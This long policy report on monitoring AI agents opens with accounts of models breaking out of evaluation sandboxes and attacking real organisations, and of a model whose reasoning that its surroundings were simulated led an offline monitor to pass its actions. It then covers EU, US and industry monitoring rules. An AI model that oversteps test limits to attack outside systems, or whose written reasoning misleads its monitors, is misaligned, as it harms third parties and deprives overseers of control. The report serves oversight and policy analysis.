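On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests.

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a made-up target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model attacked real organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately reported attacks in a test where it had deliberately given models internet access.

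| Model | What happened | When | When noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's information | January 2026 | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked the same company in four runs and copied user data | April at the earliest | 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | April at the earliest | 24 July |
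| Anthropic's internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | April at the earliest | 24 July |
| OpenAI models | Entered Hugging Face's systems | July | By 21 July |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by the UK institute | Acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs | 25–28 July | By 4 August |

Anthropic had the evidence in its transcripts all along. It began reading them on 23 July and found the first three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The office of Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company that nothing suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair, because another company's disclosure prompted the search.

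The first search covered 141,006 runs but missed a group of transcripts it should have included. Anthropic found the January incident only when it gathered those transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Because this larger search took only weeks, cost was probably not the main reason Anthropic hadn't read the original 141,006 runs earlier.

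Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company's work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had already admitted errors in the company's monitoring and said that its standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

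### What the monitors would have caught

Sampling explains only part of the failure. After the incidents, Anthropic tested its existing safeguards on three of the transcripts:

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have flagged the incident |
| Claude Code's automated check | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
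| Classifiers on customers' use | Would have blocked the session | Would have blocked the session | Would have blocked the session |

The offline monitor did worst on Mythos 5, the case that worries Anthropic most. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The research model's reasoning instead helped the monitor, which caught the incident only after the model described the harm it had done.

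Anthropic's own investigators made a similar mistake. In July they relied on the models' written reasoning and concluded that the models had believed they were in a simulation. They later altered the evidence in the transcripts and reran the models from those points. By September they thought the reasoning had been biased towards whatever let the models continue. The company now regrets basing such strong claims on what the models wrote.

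The customer classifiers did best, but they would also prevent the tests. They blocked each session almost immediately, probably because the instructions described a cyberattack. Anthropic switches the classifiers off in these tests to measure what a model can do. A useful monitor for such tests has to allow attacks on the practice target and stop attacks on anything else, which is much harder than recognising hacking.

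Even a perfect monitor would probably have missed the Opus 4.7 attack at the August sampling rates. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the attack on the real company took about 150 actions, and the offline monitor would have flagged about half of them. A 0.2% sample had roughly a 14% chance of including a flagged action if Anthropic sampled individual actions at random, but only a 0.2% chance if it sampled whole runs. A published sampling rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also says whether it samples actions or runs.

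### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic paused its own cybersecurity tests briefly and those run by partners for longer. It then added a classifier that checks for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the company built the monitors with those incidents in mind.

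The company also added a similar classifier to its higher-risk training environments and, by the end of August, had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest agents. The rates in the Risk Report may therefore understate how much it monitors now. It is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which was part of the problem with the deleted jobs.

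Partners that test unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards must now commit to keeping the test environment off the internet by default and verifying this before every evaluation. They should also check that the task is solvable, because agents tend to look elsewhere when the intended target is unreachable. During the test, a monitor with a list of off-limits systems should end the exercise if the model accesses one.

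More automated monitoring won't help if people ignore its warnings. Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, and it is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. METR is investigating the four break-ins under an agreement that gives it access to transcripts and employees for at least eight weeks.

The internet restriction would have made the most difference of all these changes. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But isolation would not have been enough for OpenAI, whose models got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. A company that tests strong hacking models needs both a sealed environment and a monitor that can stop the models.

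### What is known about customers' agents

Anthropic applies stricter blocking to customers' agents than it did to its own test agents. Classifiers check the inputs and outputs of its generally available models in real time and block prohibited activity such as developing malware. The main exception is Mythos 5, which goes only to invited organisations and runs without the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with those safeguards. For Mythos 5, Anthropic relies more on choosing who gets access, and it is preparing rules for those customers similar to the ones for its testing partners.

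Anthropic also looks for misuse that the classifiers don't stop. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes groups that abused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show that the company catches some serious misuse, but not what share it catches. In its public commitments, Anthropic says it regularly updates its detection methods, including classifiers, in response to how people use its models.

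Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published sampling rates for customers' agents like those for its internal ones. They have good reason to withhold some details that criminals could use. But publishing the overall share of traffic that monitors read, the number of cases that people review and the usual response time would help honest customers much more than criminals. A business deciding how much monitoring to do itself needs to know how much the developer already does.

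### Thirty-day records and privacy

Anthropic is moving towards keeping records for 30 days when customers use its most capable models. This would include customers who have so far chosen to have no records kept.

Anthropic's main argument is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Someone planning a cyberattack or developing a biological weapon can ask a series of questions that each look harmless. If Anthropic deletes every request once it has answered it, nobody can connect them. The Risk Report also makes a second argument, which ai.rud.is finds more practical. Criminals sometimes steal a customer's account or access key and use it to attack that same customer. Anthropic says it has seen such attacks and caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time.

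The objection is that customers lose control of sensitive information. An agent's records might include patients' notes, legal advice or a company's source code, and the wholesaler's would include its suppliers' bank details. These records can leak, a court can demand them, and the developer's staff may be able to read them. Some hospitals and banks may have chosen to have no records kept because their own rules require it. ai.rud.is predicts that heavily regulated customers will start leaving Anthropic over the change, even though it calls the company's reasoning a standard argument for keeping security records.

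There is a strong case for keeping some records, particularly for models that could do serious damage, but the case for keeping them for 30 days is weaker because Anthropic has given no figures for how long the attacks it caught had lasted. If nearly all of them were detectable within a week, keeping records for seven days would provide most of the protection with less risk to privacy. Anthropic could publish those figures without identifying any customer. It could also let people read only the sessions that an automated monitor has flagged.

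Thirty days is also too short for investigating problems that are discovered late. Anthropic could check the contractors' exchanges, and find the January break-in in August, only because it had kept those records for much longer. Keeping everything for a year would be hard to justify to customers, but a company could keep flagged sessions for longer and delete the rest after a month. Customers who may need older records will have to keep their own. The wholesaler discovered the Halden fraud after five weeks, when a developer with a 30-day limit would already have deleted the agent's reasoning.

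## What the EU AI Act and other AI laws require

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, and most businesses that use agents, including the wholesaler, have never written one. Laws are harder to change and apply to more companies. The most detailed is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It requires several kinds of monitoring, but most of these duties have not yet taken effect. Whether they cover a system depends on its purpose or on how much computation was used to train its model, and how much the system does unsupervised matters only after that is settled.

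### Two triggers: use and training compute

The Act's most detailed monitoring rules apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its intended purpose is on a list in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the specific uses named within each area count. These include scoring a person's creditworthiness but not a company's, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the wholesaler's payment agent is not high-risk, even though it can lose €18,400 in two minutes. The same agent would be high-risk if the wholesaler used it to rank applicants for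 warehouse jobs.

Having a person approve an agent's decisions doesn't change the agent's risk class. A provider can exempt a listed system that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work and doesn't profile people, but adding a person to sign off the results doesn't qualify a system for the exemption. This avoids the flaw in Narayanan and Nagaraj's risk score, where human approval put even the most dangerous agent in the lowest tier. The European Commission's draft guidelines also treat linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. An employer therefore couldn't escape the rules by using separate agents to read CVs, score them and send rejections.

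The other trigger applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie most agents. The Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Leading models passed that threshold around 2023. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and may consider its autonomy and access to tools when doing so. But a developer whose model is above the threshold has the same basic duties whether customers use it to answer questions or have it work alone for a week.

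Neither trigger depends on how much freedom a user gives an agent. If the wholesaler stopped approving large payments, its agent would move from level 4 to level 5 on the autonomy scale described earlier, but the wholesaler's legal position would stay the same. This is a weakness, but both triggers are practical because a seller knows what it is selling a system for, and a developer knows how much computation it has used, before anyone starts using the product. Autonomy, by contrast, depends on settings that each customer can change in an afternoon.

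### Where autonomy matters

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) repeat the Act's definition of an AI system, which mentions "varying levels of autonomy", a phrase that excludes very few systems. Autonomy matters more once a system is high-risk, because Article 14(3) requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

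One hiring agent might suggest a ranking to a recruiter who reads every CV, while another rejects 300 applicants overnight. Both are high-risk under the EU AI Act, but the second needs stronger oversight. Its provider might hold rejections until a person has checked a sample, or have a second AI model review every decision. The Act doesn't specify which, and it doesn't define levels of autonomy, so a provider and a regulator could easily disagree about what is enough. Technical standards, which are late, should eventually supply some of the detail.

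### The monitoring duties in order

The Act fixes few of the settings for monitoring intensity. It sets a minimum period for keeping records and deadlines for reporting incidents, but no minimum for coverage or recall and no limit on how long a flag can wait before someone reads it.

Logging comes first because the other duties depend on it. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes of these logs: helping people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting the business using the system monitor its operation. These purposes leave open much of what to record. A log showing only which applicants the agent rejected would hardly serve them, because an investigator would also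 need the CVs, the agent's instructions and anything it had looked up. It is unclear whether the log should include the chain of thought.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

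It is hard to tell whether a company has met these requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The testers who missed most of Claude Code's dangerous commands would probably have passed a checklist, since they saw each request and could refuse it. Regulators should therefore ask for experiments, at least where an agent's decision is usually final. For example, an employer could plant a few dozen bad decisions each quarter and count how many its reviewers catch.

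The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for the business that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would have been long enough to investigate the Halden fraud, but the duty doesn't cover payment agents.

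The provider, which puts the system on the market under its own name, must keep monitoring it after the sale. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires a written plan and systematic collection of performance data throughout the system's life, in proportion to the risk. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which is useful for agents that work together. Deployers hold much of this data but must pass information to the provider only "where relevant".

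#### Incident reports

The European Commission (2025) lists what counts as a serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives these deadlines for telling the authorities:

| Incident | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
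|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure disrupted, or a widespread infringement affecting several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The first report can be incomplete. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the cause. This rule matters for agents because a developer's natural response to an incident is to rewrite the agent's instructions or replace its model the same day.

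These deadlines are weak because they start when a company becomes aware of the incident, and a company with poor monitoring may never become aware. Discrimination is especially easy to miss because it may be visible only in approval rates across many decisions, as de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues showed with loans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removes one obstacle by letting deployers process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias, but it doesn't require them to look for bias.

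### How developers and deployers divide the duties

A hiring agent may involve three companies: a developer that trains the model, a software firm that builds a hiring tool on it, and an employer that uses the tool. The software firm is then the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the developer is a supplier. The developer and the software firm must agree in writing on the information and technical access the software firm needs to comply.

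A business that buys a general-purpose agent and uses it to rank CVs has more duties, because putting the agent to a high-risk use makes the business its provider. The business then takes on the provider's duties, including the monitoring plan. The European Union now requires the original provider to help by handing over documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

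A sentence in a developer's terms of use could therefore leave the wholesaler with all the duties of a provider but little of the information it needs to carry them out. The developer has a fair reason to include such a sentence, since it can't prepare for every use a customer might invent. But if it knows that many customers use its agent for hiring, it should either support that use or block it.

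### Developers of the largest models

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The law firm Freshfields notes that this reporting duty, in Article 55, is separate from the one for high-risk systems.

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes how developers can meet these duties. The duties are legally binding whether or not a developer signs the code. The European Union notes that such codes have limited legal effect and that following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

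Signatories to the Code are expected to write a safety framework and keep assessing a model's risks after release. The Code lists monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard, but sets no minimum coverage. Its incident rules fit agents better than Article 73 does, because they include a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. Such a breach is much more like the break-ins of 2026 than most of the harms listed for high-risk systems are.

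### Which duties apply today

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the Digital Omnibus postponed most of them, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. It did not change the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
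|---|---|---|
| Logging, human oversight, deployer monitoring and record-keeping | Providers and deployers of systems for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring after sale and incident reports | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect yet |
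| Risk assessment and incident reports for models with systemic risk | Model developers | 2 August 2025 |

On a literal reading, the duties in the third row, monitoring after sale and reporting incidents, already apply, but it is hard to see which systems they could cover yet. They are in the Act's ninth chapter, and the European Union postponed three sections of the third. One of those postponed sections contains the rules that make a system high-risk. The Commission's template for monitoring plans also isn't due until September 2027.

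Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* shows that, for general-purpose models, the original timetable delayed only Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine developers. That article has applied since August 2026. The monitoring-related duties that the EU can enforce today therefore fall almost entirely on a handful of model developers rather than on the businesses that use agents.

Many hiring agents will still be exempt in December 2027. The rules won't apply to a system already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly afterward. The exemption covers new copies of the same type and model, so a vendor could keep selling an old design to new customers. Public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline. The exemption may matter less for agents than for other software, because vendors often replace the underlying model. A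 much stronger model would presumably count as a significant change, but the amendment doesn't settle this.

### The same agent in hiring and on the servers

Suppose that in 2028 the wholesaler buys one new agent for two jobs. In the personnel department it ranks job applicants and rejects the weakest. In the IT department it manages the servers, with permission to install software, change passwords and delete files. The model, the software and the level of autonomy are the same in both jobs.

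| | Screening applicants | Managing servers |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the Act? | Yes | No |
| Logs | Automatic, kept for at least six months | No requirement |
| Human oversight | A competent person who can override and stop the agent | No requirement |
| Notice | The wholesaler tells applicants that it uses AI | No requirement |
| Monitoring after sale | The provider follows a written plan | No requirement |
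| Serious incidents | The provider reports within 2 to 15 days | No requirement |

Annex III clearly covers the hiring job. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard includes CV screening in its list of covered uses. In one of its examples, the European Commission concludes that a system whose recommendations affect which candidates employers see can't use the exemptions.

The server job would be high-risk only if the agent were a safety component of critical infrastructure, and a wholesaler's servers are not critical infrastructure. Even at a company that runs critical infrastructure, most server agents would probably fall outside the rules. Addleshaw Goddard says the test is whether the system directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, and that cybersecurity tools are a different category. An agent that controlled a data centre's fire suppression would probably count, while one that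 installed security updates would not. The European Union has also excluded systems used only for automation, convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

Even if a server agent did count, its provider might have little to report under the Act. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, describes a Commission proposal for sectors that already report incidents under equivalent rules, such as the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2. Providers in those sectors would report only violations of fundamental rights under the Act, and everything else under their sector's own rules.

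Whether this difference in duties matches the danger depends on who suffers the harm. The Act is right to protect applicants, because a rejected applicant bears the loss, can't see how the agent reached its decision and has no say in how closely the wholesaler monitors it. The wholesaler loses little from rejecting good candidates unfairly, so without a legal duty it will probably monitor too lightly. If the agent wipes a server, the wholesaler pays for most of the damage, so it already has a strong reason to prevent it.

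The lack of any duty to monitor agents on servers is much harder to defend. An agent with an administrator's password can delete the company's backups, expose customers' data or attack other companies, and some of that damage is permanent. During the 2026 tests, models broke into real organisations' systems, and the victims had no more control over those agents than job applicants have over a hiring tool. Data protection and cybersecurity laws cover some of these harms, but they don't require anyone to monitor the agent itself. The Act's duties would match the danger better if they also applied to agents that can take irreversible actions on important systems without approval.

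### Open-weight models

Developers that publish a model's weights generally can't monitor how others use it. The Act partly allows for this by requiring providers to keep a high-risk system's logs only "when under their control" (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*). Deployers' duty to keep logs has a similar limit.

This works fairly well for an honest business. If the wholesaler ran a hiring agent on its own servers with an open-weight model, it would hold every log and could read all of the model's reasoning, which developers of closed models often hide, so it could monitor the agent in more depth than a customer of a closed model could. But it would have to build or buy the monitor itself, and nobody else would be looking for patterns across many customers.

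Deliberate misuse is harder to address, because a criminal who runs the model at home won't monitor it. The developer can't screen the traffic with a classifier, suspend an account or recall downloaded copies. If the model is above the systemic-risk threshold, the developer must still assess its risks and report serious incidents, but it will learn of an incident only if a victim, a researcher or a journalist discovers it first.

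The European Union came close to admitting this in its new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. According to the ban's explanation, companies that keep effective control of a system, such as through a website, could track and report misuse. For other companies, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how they released the system, including whether they published it as open source. This is sensible because the law can't usefully demand technically impossible monitoring, but it means that safeguards for open-weight models have to work before release. A developer that plans to rely on monitoring to make a dangerous ability acceptable shouldn't publish the weights of a model with that ability.

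The Act also requires suppliers of general-purpose models to sign written agreements with providers of high-risk systems, even if the model is open source. Suppliers of other open-source tools are exempt. It is unclear how this would work for a model that anyone can download without signing anything.

### California and New York on internal deployment

Two American states regulate the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is due to take effect in January 2027. Both focus on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Neither creates monitoring duties for businesses such as the wholesaler.

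California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover agents that a developer uses internally, which the EU's rules for high-risk systems mostly don't cover. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, explains that both laws and the EU's Code of Practice require developers to plan for the risks of internal use, carry out the plan, and report on their safeguards and the remaining risk.

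| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Plan and risk reports | Plan and risk reports |
| Minimum level of monitoring | None | None |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for further violations |

These laws mainly require developers to publish their promises and keep them. If a developer says in its published framework that it monitors all its internal coding agents, California can fine it for not doing so. This is an improvement on a voluntary policy, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. OpenAI keeps its legal framework separate from its Preparedness Framework, which reduces what it legally promises, whether or not the company intended that.

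By default, SB 53 has large developers send California a summary of their assessments of internal risk every three months. Maheshwari and colleagues note that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and a period that short could fall entirely between two summaries. They recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, including an argument for why this is safe. Their guidance suits the pace of development better, but the states haven't made it a rule.

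California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way. A rule covering any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems would be simpler and would have applied to all the break-ins of 2026.

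### Guidance written for agents

Governments have addressed agents' autonomy more in voluntary guidance than in law. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, to decide when a person must approve an action, and to monitor the agent in use. In the United States, NIST has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues find that the two efforts agree on monitoring agents as they run, limiting their autonomy, keeping their actions traceable and preserving people's ability to oversee them.

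Neither document is binding. The EU has barely begun to address agents in its laws. The Digital Omnibus does mention "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes that describe what certification bodies are qualified to assess.

Singapore's approach would suit the wholesaler's payment agent much better than the Act does, because it starts from what the agent can do and how freely it can act. Companies can follow it now instead of waiting for 2027. Contracts can also make guidance binding. For instance, the wholesaler's bank could require a blocking monitor and six months of logs for automatic payments, which is more than any of these AI laws requires for that agent.

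## How aviation, finance, medicine and road transport adjust monitoring

AI laws set almost no figures for how closely anyone must monitor an agent, but some older safety rules set them for monitoring in other industries. A US airline must review its operations if its engine failures exceed a fixed rate, and a European trading firm's systems must raise an alarm within five seconds of a problem. These rules also show which reasons regulators accept for monitoring less, and there are usually very few.

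### Aviation

If one engine fails on a twin-engine airliner, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the other engine. Regulators therefore once kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, which ruled out many direct ocean routes. ETOPS (extended operations) lets airlines fly them farther from airports if the engines are reliable enough. The main measure is the shutdown rate, the number of in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over the past 12 months. An eight-hour flight on two engines adds 16 engine-hours.

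For each tier of routes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets one limit that applies when it approves an aircraft type, another for the manufacturer's whole world fleet after approval, and a third for each airline's own fleet.

| Longest permitted flight to an airport on one engine | Shutdown rate for approval | World-fleet limit afterwards | Airline must investigate above |
|---|---|---|---|
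| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, with a list of fixes that would bring it to 0.02 | 0.05, then 0.02 once airlines have made the fixes | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last two columns of the middle row also apply to North Pacific routes of up to 207 minutes. Defense Daily calculates that a rate of 0.01 means one shutdown in about 6,200 eight-hour flights.

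Under the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the standard way to earn approval is for the world fleet to fly at least 250,000 engine-hours. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, that would include about five shutdowns, so the FAA has some failures to count. In the past, according to the Federal Register (2003), an aircraft normally also had to spend a year on 120-minute routes before it could fly 180-minute ones.

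Boeing's 777 took a faster route, under 1994 FAA conditions that set out how it could get 180-minute approval from its first day in service. The current version, Early ETOPS, replaces the service record with tests. The manufacturer has to correct relevant problems found on its earlier aircraft, run an engine and then take it completely apart, and fly the longest diversions with one engine off. The FAA then requires the manufacturer to track and resolve problems for the first 250,000 engine-hours, and for longer if the shutdown rate is still too high or unstable. A manufacturer with less evidence before approval therefore has to monitor more afterwards.

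When an airline's engine shutdown rate exceeds its limit, the FAA's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* requires the airline to look for common causes across its operations and report its findings and any corrective action within 30 days. Exceeding the limit doesn't automatically shorten the airline's routes. The manufacturer must send airlines instructions for keeping the world-fleet rate within its limit. Airlines must also report individual shutdowns within 96 hours, along with events that the shutdown rate doesn't count, such as an engine that keeps running but doesn't produce the desired power.

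On the longer routes, the limit on engine shutdowns is looser for a single airline than for the world fleet, presumably because a small fleet's shutdown rate varies more by chance. An airline with ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulates 80,000 engine-hours. If its true rate is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, it will average 1.6 shutdowns a year but has about a 22% chance of three or more, which would put it over the limit of 0.03. A business with a few agents would have the same problem if it reacted to every small rise in their error rate.

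A good record reduces this monitoring very little. The FAA may let a manufacturer report every three months instead of monthly, but the airline must still check the aircraft before every ETOPS flight and track its oil consumption continuously. The FAA's *Appendix P to Part 121* also requires airlines to keep monitoring engine reliability after approval. A good record can earn an airline longer routes, but these come with stricter limits. After a good year, the wholesaler could similarly raise the limit on invoices its payment agent can pay without asking from €5,000 to €10,000, while the AI monitor continued to read every payment.

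Another ETOPS rule aims to prevent mistakes that could disable both engines at once. An airline generally may not work on the same critical system of both engines during one maintenance visit. If it can't avoid this, it must use different technicians or have a second qualified person supervise, and then test the work. A business that has a copy of its agent monitor that agent runs the same risk, because one flaw could affect both.

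### Trading algorithms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) imposes duties on investment firms that use algorithms to trade, whether or not they have reached a threshold of capability or had an accident. Many of these duties vary with the scale and complexity of the firm's business.

The controls follow an order from the moment the firm creates it to the days after the trade:

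1. Before deployment, the firm limits how many financial instruments the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up, and how many markets it may use.
2. Before each order leaves, automated checks block unusual prices, oversized orders and excessive numbers of messages. A separate control disables the system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on.
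3. During trading, the trader in charge and an independent risk team both monitor the algorithm in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.
4. In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality".
5. Afterwards, software searches all orders for signs of market manipulation and normally produces alerts by the start of the next trading day.

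The firm must also be able to trace every order to the algorithm and the trader or client responsible. Otherwise, it might have to stop everything because it couldn't identify the faulty part. Once a year, it tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Trading venues also monitor activity, and their alerts have the same five-second limit, according to EUR-Lex.

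The regulation's introduction calls for cautious limits and more intensive monitoring when a firm introduces an algorithm, even if the same algorithm has already worked well on another market. Later, the firm can take its experience into account when it sets its risk limits, but real-time monitoring continues however long the algorithm has worked well.

The five-second limit applies only to the alert, after which the firm must act "as soon as possible". In the Halden fraud, the transfer came a minute after the account number was changed, so even an alert within five seconds would have left a clerk less than a minute to understand it and intervene. A kill function would have been useless once the bank had executed the transfer. The automatic checks before each order are therefore the most useful part of these rules for a payment agent.

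The regulation was written for trading software in general, and Macfarlanes, a law firm, notes that it doesn't mention AI. In a non-binding briefing for national supervisors published in February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), said it expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments.

### US banks' models and agents

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on the risks of these models. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) ties oversight to a model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much the bank's decisions rely on it. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. If a bank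 urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is unenforceable, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded systems still come under the general expectations for risk management at banks.

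In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework that directly addresses agents (OCC, 2026). It suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure, how much decision-making the bank has handed over and how much people oversee the agent, rather than on technical sophistication. According to the framework, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

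According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adjust its metrics and alert thresholds to an agent's autonomy, the consequences of its actions and how fast the agent changes. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The advice is sensible, but the framework sets no enforceable requirements for banks and contains nothing as concrete as the five-second rule for trading alerts.

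### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a medical device before sale and requires another review if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for manufacturers that want to retrain their AI software regularly. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the manufacturer will test and introduce the changes.

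Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the software still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The company wouldn't need to make a new submission to the FDA for an update that met this condition, but it would for one that made the software recommend treatment, because the plan didn't cover that change.

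After a medical device is sold, monitoring depends heavily on incident reports. A manufacturer has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again. The deadline falls to five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals' duties include reporting deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days.

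The FDA can tighten monitoring by ordering a manufacturer to study a device in use, usually for up to three years. It can do this for certain devices of moderate or high risk, such as those whose failure would probably have serious health consequences. It also loosens reporting for many devices by letting manufacturers summarise malfunctions every three months instead of reporting each one separately. A new type of device generally has to have been on the market for two years to qualify. Manufacturers must still report each death or serious injury individually.

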